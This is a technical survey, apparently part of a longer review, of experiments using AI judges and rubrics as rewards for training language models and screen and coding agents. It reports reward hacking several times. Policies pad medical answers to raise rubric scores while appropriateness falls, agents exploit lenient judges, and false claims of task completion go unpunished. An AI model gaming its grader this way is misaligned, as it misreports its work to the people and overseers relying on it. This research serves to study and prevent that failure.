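The direct way to test whether a judge's grades make a good reward is to change the judge, train the same model again and compare the results. Researchers have done this mostly with models that write one answer to a question, because those runs cost little. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a small model in about an hour on eight GPUs, and two judges graded its 6,400 answers for $4.46. Rosset and colleagues' judge makes about 65 model calls per trajectory, so grading 6,400 agent attempts would take over 400,000 calls. The agent would also have to make each attempt in real software first.

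### Verdict format, ties and accuracy

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* varies three parts of the judging method. The judge marks each criterion true or false, or rates it from 0 to 10. It writes a critique before the verdict, after it or not at all. It grades either one criterion per call or all of them together. Two small policies (models in training), Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-1.7B, learned to answer medical and science questions through GRPO with groups of eight. Their judge was either Qwen2.5-3B or the stronger GPT-OSS-20B. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, then graded each trained policy on two sets of test questions.

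The paper measures ties in two ways. The tie rate is the share of pairs within a group that have equal rewards, and the uniform-group rate is the share of groups in which all rewards are equal. If six answers in a group of eight earn 0.8 and the other two earn 0.6 and 0, then 15 of the 28 pairs tie, a rate of 53.6%. The group still provides a training signal for GRPO because its rewards aren't all equal.

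When the judge wrote a critique before each true-or-false verdict and assessed one criterion per call, tie rates ranged from 26% to 38% and uniform-group rates from 3% to 8%. Uniform groups were rare because the reward adds up several criteria. Ratings reduced the uniform-group rate in seven of eight settings, and policies trained on ratings scored higher in 10 of 16 comparisons. If the two formats were equally good, ratings would still do better in at least 10 of 16 comparisons nearly a quarter of the time. Policies trained on ratings scored higher in seven of eight comparisons with the stronger judge, by about one point out of 100 on average, and in three of eight with the weaker judge.

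Other results in the same paper suggest that ties explain little of the difference. The table gives uniform-group rates early in training and the final scores on both test sets.

| Change to the judging method | Policy and subject | Uniform groups | Test scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict before critique, weaker judge | Qwen2.5-1.5B, medicine | 7% → 13% | 14.0 → 15.3, 26.6 → 27.5 |
| Verdict before critique, weaker judge | Qwen3-1.7B, medicine | 8% → 14% | 26.0 → 26.1, 31.3 → 32.4 |
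| No critique, stronger judge | Qwen3-1.7B, medicine | 6% → 39% | 26.1 → 26.2, 32.1 → 32.3 |
| All criteria in one call, weaker judge | Qwen3-1.7B, science | 3% → 34% | 55.8 → 54.7, 51.6 → 49.4 |

With the weaker judge, putting the verdict first produced more ties in all four settings, yet the trained policies did better in all eight comparisons. In the third row, more than a third of groups provided no signal, and the policy did no worse. Grading all criteria in one call lowered the policies' scores, but it also made the weaker judge more lenient, especially towards criteria early in the list. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) reports a similar result. Sparse rewards left only about 6.5% of groups with a useful signal. A denser reward built from retrieval statistics fixed that but didn't improve task performance, and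 only adding a rubric based on expert knowledge did both.

For two of the three choices, the more accurate option usually also trained the better policy. Verdict-first judging was the most accurate method in five of eight settings and trained the best policy in 12 of 16 comparisons. Grading everything in one call lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings and trained the better policy in only 6 of 16 comparisons. Ratings were the exception. With GPT-OSS-20B, they were less accurate than true-or-false verdicts in all four settings but usually trained better policies. Part of this accuracy gap may come from how the paper scores the two formats. A true-or-false verdict gets full credit if it matches the majority of three reference models, whereas a rating loses a tenth of full credit for each point by which it differs from their average, so a rating of 10 gets 0.8 when the references average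 8.

Gupta and Joshi mention a clearer mismatch, in which a checklist judge was less accurate than specialised reward models on a standard benchmark but trained better policies. Large differences in accuracy still matter, though. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained the same policy with each of two judges. The weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of three frontier models on 83% of medical criteria, and the stronger, GPT-OSS-120B, on 92%. Every 25 steps, they checked the criteria that the judge had newly credited. The share of these that all three panel models rejected rose from 39% to 65% under the weaker judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% under the stronger one. On HealthBench, the policy trained with the weaker judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the other policy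 was still improving at the end.

Ratings would help an agent only if the judge could tell a half-met criterion from an unmet one in a long record. The weaker judge may have failed to do this even for short answers. But ratings could also help agents more than they helped these policies, because an agent that rarely succeeds at a task with few criteria will produce groups of attempts with more uniform scores. The accuracy results would apply to agents only if developers measured the judge's accuracy on attempts from late in training, since its errors can grow as the policy learns to exploit them.

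### The choice of judge model

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base separately with each of five judges, using the same rubrics. Each judge read the whole rubric and gave the answer a single grade. On HealthBench, the untrained model scored 25.7. The trained models scored between 29.6, with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as judge, and 33.9, with GPT-4o-mini. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, the trained models scored between 34.5 and 40.6. The model trained with DeepSeek-V3.1 as judge had nearly the highest HealthBench score, at 33.8, but the lowest GPQA Diamond score.

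Part of this spread comes from how Liu and colleagues measured it. GPT-4o-mini was both a training judge and the grader of the HealthBench answers. When GLM-5.3-Flash regraded them, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini fell from 33.9 to 30.8, while the one trained with DeepSeek fell only from 33.8 to 33.2. The range of science scores narrowed to 36.1–38.4 when they tested one policy per judge with the answer choices in ten different orders. The runs also lasted only 100 steps, which may be too few to reveal a weakness like the one Mahmoud and colleagues found in GPT-4o-mini. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment in which policies took between 68 and 478 steps to exploit biases that researchers had planted in a judge.

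The judge model doesn't always matter this much. *QUBRIC* (2026) changed only the training judge and got policies of comparable quality with a 32-billion-parameter model, a 235-billion-parameter model and a proprietary frontier model as the judge. The closest evidence on longer interactions comes from *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), which trains caregiver agents over many turns. A judge from another model family ranked the trajectories similarly to the training judge, with a rank correlation of at least 0.84 for every part of the reward. The paper infers that a different judge would have trained a similar agent, but it didn't train an agent with a different judge. As with the judges in Diks and colleagues' study, a high correlation across different tasks wouldn't show that the judges agree about attempts at the same task.

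### Combining two judges

Liu and colleagues also trained policies on the combined grades of two judges. Their method starts from each judge's expected grade $E$ on a scale from 1 to 5, the probability readout that *RewardVerse* tested without training a policy. The judge may return only a grade, so a program can take the probabilities at that one position, discard anything that isn't a digit from 1 to 5, and rescale the rest to sum to one. With $p(k)$ as the probability of grade $k$, the judge's confidence is

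$$c=\frac{1}{1+\sum_{k=1}^{5}(k-E)^2\,p(k)}$$

The sum is the variance of the grade, so confidence is 1 when the judge puts all its probability on one grade and falls to 0.2 when it is split evenly between 1 and 5. The reward is the judges' average expected grade, weighted by confidence and divided by five:

$$r=\frac{1}{5}\cdot\frac{\sum_j c_jE_j}{\sum_j c_j}$$

The judge in the earlier example, which put 10% on a 3, 60% on a 4 and 30% on a 5, has an expected grade of 4.2 and a confidence of 0.74. A second judge, split evenly between 2 and 4, has an expected grade of 3 and a confidence of 0.5. The average weighted by confidence is 3.71, compared with 3.60 for a plain average.

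One weakness of the weighting is that a judge can be confident and wrong. In a later run, one rubric required the answer to say that nobody should override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow. The answer argued the opposite, but GPT-4o-mini gave it an expected grade of 4.99, which implies almost complete confidence. Another weakness is that the weights change from one answer to the next, so a judge's general strictness no longer cancels out within the group. If one judge is always a full grade more generous than the other, moving a tenth of the weight towards it raises the answer's combined grade by 0.1, even though the answer is no better.

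The second part of the method drops answers on which the judges disagree. If their grades differ by more than a set share of the scale's range (30%, or 1.2 grades, for the health questions), the answer's reward becomes the mean of the other answers in its group, which makes its advantage zero. Suppose two judges agree about invoice attempts A, B and C but give D mean grades of 4.5 and 2.5, because only one of them accepts its false claim of success. D's reward becomes 4.25, the mean of the others, and the four advantages become +1.41, 0, −1.41 and 0. Training no longer discourages the false claim. It also discourages C far more strongly than before, when C's advantage was −0.17, because D no longer pulls the group mean down.

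| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Gemini alone | 29.6 |
| DeepSeek alone | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 33.9 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain average | 30.7 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain average, disputed answers dropped | 34.7 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted by confidence | 33.0 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, whole-number grades, disputed answers dropped | 29.5 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted by confidence, disputed answers dropped | 36.4 |

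The plain average of Gemini and DeepSeek scored between the two judges. An average need not beat its better member. If the better judge's errors have variance $\sigma_1^2$ and the worse judge's have variance $\sigma_2^2$, and the errors are independent, the average has an error variance of $(\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2)/4$. This is lower than $\sigma_1^2$ only if $\sigma_2^2$ is less than three times $\sigma_1^2$. If the errors correlate at 0.44, the figure implied by the nine judges in Gupta and Joshi's survey, the limit falls to about 1.8 times. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) also found that a panel can do worse than its best member, in *Autorubric*, a software framework for rubric grading, though they did not train a policy. Their panel of three models matched 57.1% of reference labels for chatbot conversations, while the best of the three matched 60.4% alone.

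Dropping disputed answers seems to help, but the evidence is unstable. With Gemini and DeepSeek on a subset of 1,000 questions, dropping 5% of answers raised the score from 31.4 to 33.0, but dropping 2% lowered it to 27.3. Liu and colleagues also tried setting each judge's weight to the probability of its likeliest grade. In the example above, this would change the combined grade only from 3.71 to 3.65, yet the policy's score fell from 33.6 to 21.4, below the untrained model's score. These large effects of small changes suggest that individual training runs vary by several points, so the full method's 2.5-point lead over the best single judge could partly be luck. On GPQA Diamond, where they trained five policies per method, its lead was 0.6 points and not statistically significant.

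For long trajectories, the dropping rule would work only if disagreement between judges marked unreliable rewards and the rule kept the attempts that matter most. In four later runs with GPT-4o-mini and a newer DeepSeek model, the rule dropped 25% of answers, and GPT-4o-mini had given the higher grade to 99.6% of them, so the rule was mainly detecting where GPT-4o-mini was more lenient. With agents, lenient and strict judges are likely to disagree most about failures that look like successes, and dropping those would leave false claims of success unpunished. If both judges believed a false claim, the rule would keep the attempt and reward it. Dropping a quarter of the attempts also wastes far more time when each one takes an agent many minutes. The study tested expected grades with judges that used little or no reasoning before grading, which may be too little for a record with dozens of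 screenshots.

### Higher rubric scores and worse answers

A policy can raise its rubric score while its answers get worse. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions, each with a checklist of 20 to 30 criteria, and used the weighted sum of the judge's yes-or-no verdicts as the reward. It then measured coverage, the score on the criteria that HealthBench provides for each question, and appropriateness, the score on physicians' consensus criteria not used in training. One such consensus criterion is whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly.

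Averaged over three runs, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The answers became about four times as long. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained policy gave an answer of more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was not to bury the referral in text.

The incentive existed before any training. When the researchers edited the untrained model's answers, naming an extra medical item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered the reward by only 0.9 points, while a harmless paraphrase changed it by 1.1. When the reward is a weighted sum, a policy can make up for a missing decision by adding advice that is easy to produce.

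The paper's remedy, ProRubric, groups each checklist into two to five dimensions that follow the stages of a medical protocol, such as ruling out emergencies. A dimension earns its weight only if all its criteria hold:

$$R=\frac{\sum_k w_k\prod_{i\in I_k}q_i}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here $q_i$ is 1 if the answer complies with criterion $i$ and 0 otherwise, $I_k$ is the set of criteria in dimension $k$, and $w_k$ is their total weight. In practice, a language model rewrites each dimension's criteria as one description before training, and the judge gives one verdict per description. Each description ends with a failure clause, which is a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that fails the whole dimension. The table compares this reward with several alternatives.

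| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum of separate criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, more weight on critical criteria | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Original criteria in groups that must hold together | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One grade from 1 to 10 for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |
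| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric, four grades per dimension | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| ProRubric, one dimension | 36.9 | 33.5 |

Shorter answers and different weights barely helped, but every method that stopped scoring criteria separately recovered at least about a third of the lost appropriateness. The choice among these methods mattered much less. A single overall grade did as well as ProRubric, and giving each dimension four grades instead of two made almost no difference. With only one pass-or-fail dimension, rewards were uniform in about two-thirds of groups, yet coverage was only 1.5 points lower. This is further evidence that a policy can learn well from a reward with many ties.

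ProRubric still left appropriateness 17 points below the untrained model. Adding material still raises the reward when it satisfies another dimension, and answers remained about three times as long as before training. The same model wrote the dimensions and graded the results, although using dimensions from another model changed appropriateness by less than two points. When GPT-5.6-luna graded the results instead, the original wording in groups scored 22.4 and ProRubric scored 20.3, both above the weighted sum's 14.4 but below the untrained model's 33.7.

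Mahmoud and colleagues had seen a similar reversal even with their stronger judge, and attributed it to rubrics that leave out important kinds of failure. The two explanations are compatible, since ProRubric's failure clauses add some of what a checklist omits. Removing the clauses lowered appropriateness by 2.3 points, a small part of the 10.8-point improvement over the weighted sum.

Outside medicine, the researchers trained a separate policy for each subject. ProRubric scored lower than the weighted sum on ResearchQA, which rewards broad answers to scholarly questions, by 1.8 points with the 4B model and 0.9 with the 8B model. It also scored 0.8 points lower on GPQA Diamond with the 4B model, although that difference ranged from −5.6 to +6.6 across runs. Its average over seven benchmarks was higher than the weighted sum's, by 1.3 points with the 4B model and 1.8 with the 8B model. In science,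 grouping the original criteria without rewriting them did little to restore appropriateness.

Agents would develop the same problem if their rubrics contained many criteria that they could meet by adding easy steps or sentences. In the invoice task, an agent might earn points for opening the mail program and writing a draft without ever sending it. Giving credit only when an agent meets both "the PDF covers March" and "the accountant receives it" would remove those points, but it would also give attempt C nothing for its correct export. If criteria are independent, the expected credit for meeting one is proportional to the chance that the agent meets the rest of the group. In a group of four, an agent that meets each of the other three criteria 90% of the time gets, on average, 73% of the group's weight for meeting the fourth, compared with 3% for an agent that meets each of them 30% of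 the time. Strict grouping therefore suits agents that already complete most of a task, while weaker agents would need smaller groups or partial credit.

### A score that fell late in training

Rao and Callison-Burch trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to follow detailed instructions. They used 321 prompts, with about seven yes-or-no criteria each, and Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. The average training score rose from 77.4 in the first pass through the prompts to 82.5 in the third, then fell to 79.3 and 69.8 in the last two. On 81 validation prompts, the score rose from 75.6 to 79.5 by step 25, then fell to 62.9 by step 45.

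Repeated training on a small set of prompts is a more plausible cause of this than ordinary reward hacking, which would raise the score from the judge that supplies the reward. The policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its outputs are, fell from 1.0 to 0.3. Distance from the original model and formatting errors, two other common warning signs, stayed stable.

Rao and Callison-Burch then had GPT-5.4-mini grade new answers from the original model and the step-25 policy. The gain fell from 3.9 points to 2.3 and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.243). Both judges gave the trained policy 79.5, so the gain shrank because the original model scored higher. Both the answers and the judge changed, so the comparison can't show whether the training judge favoured the policy it was used to train. The 3.9-point gain is probably too high anyway, because Rao and Callison-Burch chose the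 best of ten checkpoints using the same 81 prompts.

A late decline like this could occur with agents if developers reuse a small set of tasks many times, and Gandhi and colleagues trained on only 90 tasks. Developers would then need separate validation tasks, and repeated attempts at each, to find the best checkpoint. If an agent succeeds half the time, a single attempt at each of 81 pass-or-fail tasks measures its success rate with a standard error of 5.6 percentage points, which is larger than either gain in this experiment.

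## Training experiments with agents that act on screens

Few researchers repeat their training runs with screen agents, because every attempt has to run in real software. A lead of two or three points may therefore be luck. Wan and colleagues came closest to a controlled test of grade levels, and they also measured how much results differ between repeated runs.

### One judge, three rewards

The agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, trained on 24 OSWorld tasks in the presentation program Impress. Each run lasted 75 updates, with attempts at each task grouped in eights. In three runs, SeekJudge supplied the reward as a pass-or-fail verdict, a continuous score, or a continuous score plus step grades. In a fourth run, OSWorld's program checks supplied it. After every 15 updates, the agent made three attempts at each of 23 other tasks. OSWorld's checks determined whether these attempts succeeded in all four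 runs, so the success rates don't depend on SeekJudge's grading.

| Reward | Success on training tasks | Success on test tasks | Successes in 345 test attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program checks, pass or fail | 43.00% | 30.43% | 105 |
| SeekJudge, pass or fail | 21.08% | 35.94% | 124 |
| SeekJudge, continuous | 24.25% | 33.62% | 116 |
| SeekJudge, continuous plus step grades | 30.06% | 38.84% | 134 |

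Changing the grade from pass or fail to a continuous score lowered test success by 2.3 points. The judge stayed the same, so this comparison isolates the effect of the number of grade levels. Adding grades for individual steps then raised test success by 5.2 points, but that change gave the reward new information as well as finer levels.

Wan and colleagues estimate from three pairs of repeated runs that test success has a standard deviation of about 2.0 points, so the difference between two single runs has a standard error of about 2.8 points. The loss of 2.3 points is smaller than that. The gain of 5.2 points is 1.8 standard errors, which is suggestive but not conclusive, especially as three pairs give only a rough estimate of the noise. The full reward beat the pass-or-fail verdict by 2.9 points, or about one standard error. The experiment therefore gives no good evidence that finer grades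 alone train a better agent, and only weak evidence that step grades do.

The reward for attempt $i$, which has $N_i$ steps, is

$$R_i=S_i^{\text{traj}}+\frac{2}{N_i}\sum_{k=1}^{N_i}S_{i,k}^{\text{step}}$$

The trajectory score $S_i^{\text{traj}}$ comes from a regression that estimates whether the attempt succeeded. The judge puts each step into one of nine classes with fixed scores. Completing a sub-goal scores 0.15, a correct choice that needs knowledge of the application scores 0.10, undoing an earlier mistake scores 0.05, and a routine step scores 0. A detour, an ignored warning or a pointless repetition scores −0.05, and a harmful wrong action or a false claim of completion scores −0.15.

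The formula averages the step scores, so an agent can't raise its reward by padding an attempt with extra steps. But averaging makes each event count for less in a long attempt. A false claim of completion lowers the reward by 0.06 in a five-step attempt and by 0.02 in a 15-step one, apart from any effect on the trajectory score. Step grades matter most when all eight attempts have nearly the same trajectory score, because group standardisation then magnifies the remaining differences. Wan and colleagues chose the multiplier of 2 before training and tried no other value.

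Another version adds each step's score to that step's own reward, so that good and bad steps in one attempt get different advantages. Across two agents and three groups of tasks, its effect on test success ranged from −10.0 to +10.3 points. Both extremes came from the operating-system tasks, and the test set had only 12 of those. Either this version helps one agent and harms the other, or runs vary by more than the estimated 2.0 points. If runs do vary more, the evidence for step grades in the Impress experiment is weaker too.

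### A judge that beat the program checks

Wan and colleagues extended the comparison to tasks in the Chrome browser and the operating system, and to a second agent, Qwen3-VL-8B. They also trained with CUAJudge, which reads many screenshots in one call, and with the judge that Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) introduced in *OS-Themis*. Both judges give only pass-or-fail verdicts. The table gives test success averaged over the three groups of tasks.

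| Reward | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program checks | 22.9% | 30.2% | 26.5% |
| CUAJudge | 24.5% | 25.1% | 24.8% |
| OS-Themis | 22.5% | 25.6% | 24.1% |
| SeekJudge, full reward | 28.0% | 31.6% | 29.8% |

Agents trained with SeekJudge scored 3.3 points higher than agents trained on the program checks. That lead is 2.9 times its standard error of 1.15, so the result is firmer than any in the Impress comparison. It is also surprising, because the same checks decided whether agents succeeded in the tests. Overfitting may explain it, since agents trained on the checks did best on the training tasks, and with eight tasks per update, each of the 12 to 24 training tasks was repeated roughly 25 to 50 times.

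Finer grades probably explain little of the full reward's lead over the program checks. On Impress, the full reward beat the checks by 8.4 points, and SeekJudge's pass-or-fail verdict alone beat them by 5.5.

SeekJudge's reward also depended partly on the program checks, because Wan and colleagues fitted the regression to OSWorld's program labels for about 1,000 attempts by the untrained agents. The regression used five of the judge's seven dimensions. It left out the goal's feasibility and clarity, which are the same for every attempt in a group. UI-TARS trained with a regression fitted to other benchmarks still reached 36.52% on Impress, 6.1 points above the agent trained on program checks.

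To check whether Qwen3-VL-8B was exploiting the judges, Wan and colleagues compared each judge's verdicts with the program's on the same training attempts. Under CUAJudge, the pass rate rose by 30.1 points during training according to the judge, but by only 5.1 according to the program. The rises were 13.7 and 9.5 points under SeekJudge, and 7.9 and 5.0 under OS-Themis. CUAJudge and OS-Themis both give two grades, yet the gap between the judge's rise and the program's was 25.0 points for CUAJudge and 2.9 for OS-Themis. The accuracy of the verdicts seems to matter far more here than the number of grades.

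### Progress and quality on phones

The *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (vivo AI Lab, 2026) describes an agent trained on hundreds of real phones. A judge counts the sub-goals that a task needs, $N_{\text{nec}}$, and the sub-goals that an attempt reached, $N_{\text{done}}$. If the attempt took $T$ steps, its reward is

$$R=0.5\,\frac{N_{\text{done}}}{N_{\text{nec}}}+0.5\,\frac{N_{\text{nec}}}{T}$$

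The report calls the two fractions progress and quality. Progress runs from 0 to 1. Quality also stays in that range if an attempt takes at least one step per necessary sub-goal, but its formula sets no upper limit. The pipeline queries the judge several times and takes a majority vote.

Quality depends on the number of sub-goals the task needs, not the number the attempt reached, so an agent gets credit for stopping early. Suppose a task needs four sub-goals and a group contains these attempts:

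| Attempt | Sub-goals reached | Steps | Progress | Quality | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct success | 4 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.90 | +0.23 |
| Long success | 4 | 12 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.67 | −1.11 |
| Short failure | 2 | 4 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 | −0.63 |
| Very early stop | 1 | 2 | 0.25 | 2.00 | 1.13 | +1.52 |

The short failure outscores the long success, and the agent that gave up after two steps scores highest. Capping quality at 1 would cut that agent's reward to 0.63, but the short failure would still outscore the long success. Applying the quality term only to successful attempts would solve both problems, because every success would then score above 0.5 and every failure below it.

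The judge also rates each step +1 if it was necessary, 0 if harmless but useless, and −1 if it pushed the task off course. The pipeline standardises these grades within each attempt and adds them to the attempt's advantage with equal weight. If nine steps get +1 and one gets −1, the mean is 0.8 and the standard deviation 0.6, so the −1 becomes −3.0 and each +1 becomes +0.33. One mistaken step grade in an otherwise clean attempt can therefore outweigh the attempt's outcome.

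Online training still raised the agent's success rate on vivo's basic benchmark from 74.9% to 82.0%, so these incentives can't have dominated. The report doesn't compare the reward with a pass-or-fail version or with one that leaves out the step grades.

The experiment compares two judging procedures used in training. In the older one, the judge made a single overall decision, and an agent could pass by meeting any one of several conditions. The newer one lists separate conditions, ties each to a particular screenshot, requires all of them to hold, and repeats the judgment five times. On a 150-task benchmark, the agent trained with the newer procedure scored 77.42%, compared with 72.52% for the older one, a difference of about seven tasks. vivo AI Lab attributes the gain to measuring the same objective more reliably. But the conditions also became stricter, so the gain may not come from repetition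 alone.

### Milestones behind a single verdict

OS-Themis also breaks a trajectory into separate checks. One model picks out milestones, such as "the camera preview is open", and another uses the screenshots before and after the relevant step to decide whether each milestone was reached. A reviewer looks for missing or overly lenient milestones, and a final judge reads all of this and returns 0 or 1.

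Without the final judge, requiring every milestone to hold recognised only 5.0% of the successful attempts in a benchmark of 1,409 trajectories, compared with 82.3% for the full system. Li and colleagues explain that an agent can often recover from an imperfect step. This may be why requiring every condition worked for BlueLM-GUI, if its conditions mostly described the finished task rather than the steps taken to complete it.

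Li and colleagues trained two agents on 96 Android tasks, with groups of four attempts, and tested them on the AndroidWorld benchmark. ZeroGUI is a simpler judge that reads the last two screenshots.

| Reward | Qwen3-VL-4B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 45.3% | 47.6% |
| ZeroGUI, 235B judge model | 46.1% | 51.7% |
| OS-Themis, 8B judge model | 50.9% | 53.4% |
| OS-Themis, 235B judge model | 51.3% | 54.7% |

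The smaller agent reached 55.6% in a longer run with 1,024 tasks. All of these rewards have two levels, so the experiment compares ways of reaching a verdict and doesn't test finer grades. OS-Themis with the small judge model and ZeroGUI with the large one were almost equally accurate on the full set of trajectories (79.3% and 79.6%), but OS-Themis trained better agents. It was slightly more accurate on phone trajectories (85.6% compared with 82.5%), which may account for part of the difference.

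The share of milestones reached could serve as a graded reward without extra judge calls, though Li and colleagues leave that to future work. A graded reward would help most with groups as small as theirs, because an agent that succeeds one time in five gets identical verdicts in 41% of groups of four.

*Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (Sumyk and Kosovan, 2026) also keeps two grades but corrects them for the judge's errors. The judge sees only the instruction and the final screenshot, and the agent trains with PPO. Inverting Gupta and Joshi's formula gives the usual correction, $(\tilde r-f^+)/(1-f^+-f^-)$. The correction is linear in the verdict, so under GRPO it would cancel unless the error rates differed between attempts in a group. With PPO it can matter, for example when a judge is more lenient on some tasks than others.

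### Partial credit from program checks

Programs can grade degrees of failure without a judge's noise. Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-GENESIS*, had a language model rebuild WeChat mini-apps as small web applications, one for each of 969 training tasks. Each application contains a function that inspects its internal state and returns a reward from 0 to 1. For "order a beef burger without onions", the function is

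$$r=\alpha\,\mathbb{I}(\text{burger in cart})+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{I}(\text{no onion in cart})$$

where $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the condition is true and 0 otherwise. With $\alpha=0.5$, a burger with onions earns 0.5. But so does an empty cart, since it contains no onions either. This is the credit for doing nothing that Fan and Yoon's offset removes, and here it also makes partial progress indistinguishable from none.

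Cao and colleagues compared these rewards with a vision-language judge's pass-or-fail verdicts on 2,000 final states. The judge gave 0 to all 1,000 states it failed, while the programs gave them varying scores such as 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Three-quarters of the states the judge failed earned at most 0.6 from the programs, and more than three-quarters of the states it passed earned over 0.8. If the functions measure progress correctly, the programs therefore capture differences in progress that the judge's verdicts omit. About 17% of the generated applications never passed their automatic tests, but Cao and colleagues kept them in the training set.

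The extra detail in the program rewards made little difference to the trained agents. On 149 tasks in the real apps, the agent trained with program rewards completed 63 (42.28%), the agent trained with the judge's verdicts completed 62 (41.61%), and the untrained agent completed 55. The two rewards differed in their source as well as their levels. Training on the program rewards with every value below 1 set to 0 would have isolated the effect of the levels.

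Other developers have adopted partial credit without such a test. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) describes large-scale training with program rewards from 0 to 1, with partial credit where appropriate. The benchmark *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) gets a fine scale by adding up many narrow checkpoints, 27 per task on average. Judges contribute 11.5% of the total score, and they answer yes-or-no checklists instead of giving open-ended grades.

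### Adding step scores to an outcome reward

Tang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *ClawGUI*, add a step reward to a pass-or-fail outcome:

$$R=R_{\text{outcome}}+R_{\text{step}}$$

After each action, a judge sees the action history and the screens before and after the action, then decides whether it helped. The two rewards are added without weights, so their ranges determine their relative influence.

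An agent trained with this reward completed 20 of 117 phone tasks (17.1%), while one trained on outcomes alone completed 17 (14.5%). Before training, the agent completed 13. Tang and colleagues attribute the three extra tasks to denser supervision, but they also changed the training algorithm. The agent trained on outcomes used GRPO, while the other used GiGPO, which also compares actions taken from the same screen in different attempts. GiGPO can distinguish between steps even when the only reward is for passing or failing the task, so it could have produced the whole gain.

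Step scores can also have many levels. Shang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents*, divide a trajectory into groups of steps that serve the same sub-goal. A judge labels how well each action was executed ("completed", "partial", "failed" or "uncertain") and what it contributed, in six categories from "milestone" to "harmful". A fixed table converts each pair of labels to 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. The sub-goal is scored in the same way. The step reward is the product of the two scores, so it can take 15 different values, and even a perfectly executed click gets 0 if its sub-goal is useless.

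Unlike BlueLM-GUI, this method standardises step rewards over all the attempts at a task. If every step in one attempt is good and every step in another is bad, the two sets of steps get different advantages, whereas BlueLM-GUI's step term would be zero for both. Shang and colleagues report higher success on OSWorld, but their method adds step-level credit as well as the extra grades. *PRO-CUA* (2026) instead gives each proposed action only a yes or a no. It combines many states and sampled actions in each update to get a useful signal.

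Zheng, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents*, reward failed and successful attempts differently. A language model extracts milestones from successful attempts, and a text-similarity score decides when a new attempt reaches one. Every step of a failed attempt gets an extra reward equal to the share of milestones reached, with a bonus for steps that reach a milestone. In a successful attempt, only the milestone steps get extra reward. The weight of this extra reward shrinks as training goes on, so the program's outcome reward gradually takes over.

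| Reward | AndroidWorld, 3B agent | AndroidWorld, 7B agent | MobileMiniWob++, 7B agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 18.1% | 32.8% | 57.6% |
| Outcome only | 26.7% | 39.7% | 51.1% |
| Process reward from a model | 27.5% | 36.2% | 58.8% |
| Milestones with outcome | 31.0% | 44.0% | 61.1% |

The milestone reward did best in every column, including on MobileMiniWob++, whose tasks the agents had not trained on. This is stronger evidence for partial credit than ClawGUI's three tasks, but it doesn't isolate the effect of grade levels either, because the milestones also change which steps get credit and adapt as the agent finds shorter routes.

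### When partial credit helps

*GUICrafter* (2026) gives cleaner evidence for graded rewards, although it involves no judge. The model learns where to click from one of two rewards. The first is 1 anywhere inside a clickable region and 0 elsewhere, and the second follows a bell curve that peaks at the region's centre. With the rest of the method unchanged, the graded reward did better on every measure on two phone benchmarks and raised clicking accuracy by 2.3% on a third. A program can measure the distance to a button exactly, so the extra levels add information without noise. The graded reward also favours the centre of a button over its edge, which the pass-or-fail reward does not.

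Even exact partial credit can hinder learning. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) trained models to satisfy two constraints at once. One reward gave half a point for each constraint satisfied, and the other gave one point only when both were satisfied. When one constraint was much easier at the start, the model with partial credit sometimes learned only that one, while the model with the all-or-nothing reward learned both. In other cases, learning failed under the all-or-nothing reward and succeeded under partial credit.

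## Training experiments with software-engineering agents

Agents that repair software already have a usable outcome reward, because a program can run the project's tests on the finished code. Researchers therefore use judges mostly to grade how the agent worked, or to choose between finished attempts. The studies below measure success on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real GitHub issues (bug reports and feature requests), so one percentage point is five issues. The agent gets the issue and the code as it stood at the time. It resolves the issue if its patch (its edits to the code) passes tests that the agent never sees.

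### Seven grades for one attempt

*Orchard* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) points out two weaknesses of the test result as a reward. It gives no signal when every attempt in a group fails, and it rewards a patch that passed by luck as much as one the agent checked carefully. The paper's judge reads the whole trajectory and the final patch, then grades the same seven dimensions for every issue. One covers the fix, and the other six cover the agent's checks on its own work.

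| Dimension | Weight | What earns full marks |
|---|---|---|
| Fix quality | 0.15 | A small patch that removes the root cause |
| Self-test relevance | 0.18 | Tests that reproduce the exact problem in the issue |
| Coverage | 0.12 | Tests of edge cases and failures as well as the main case |
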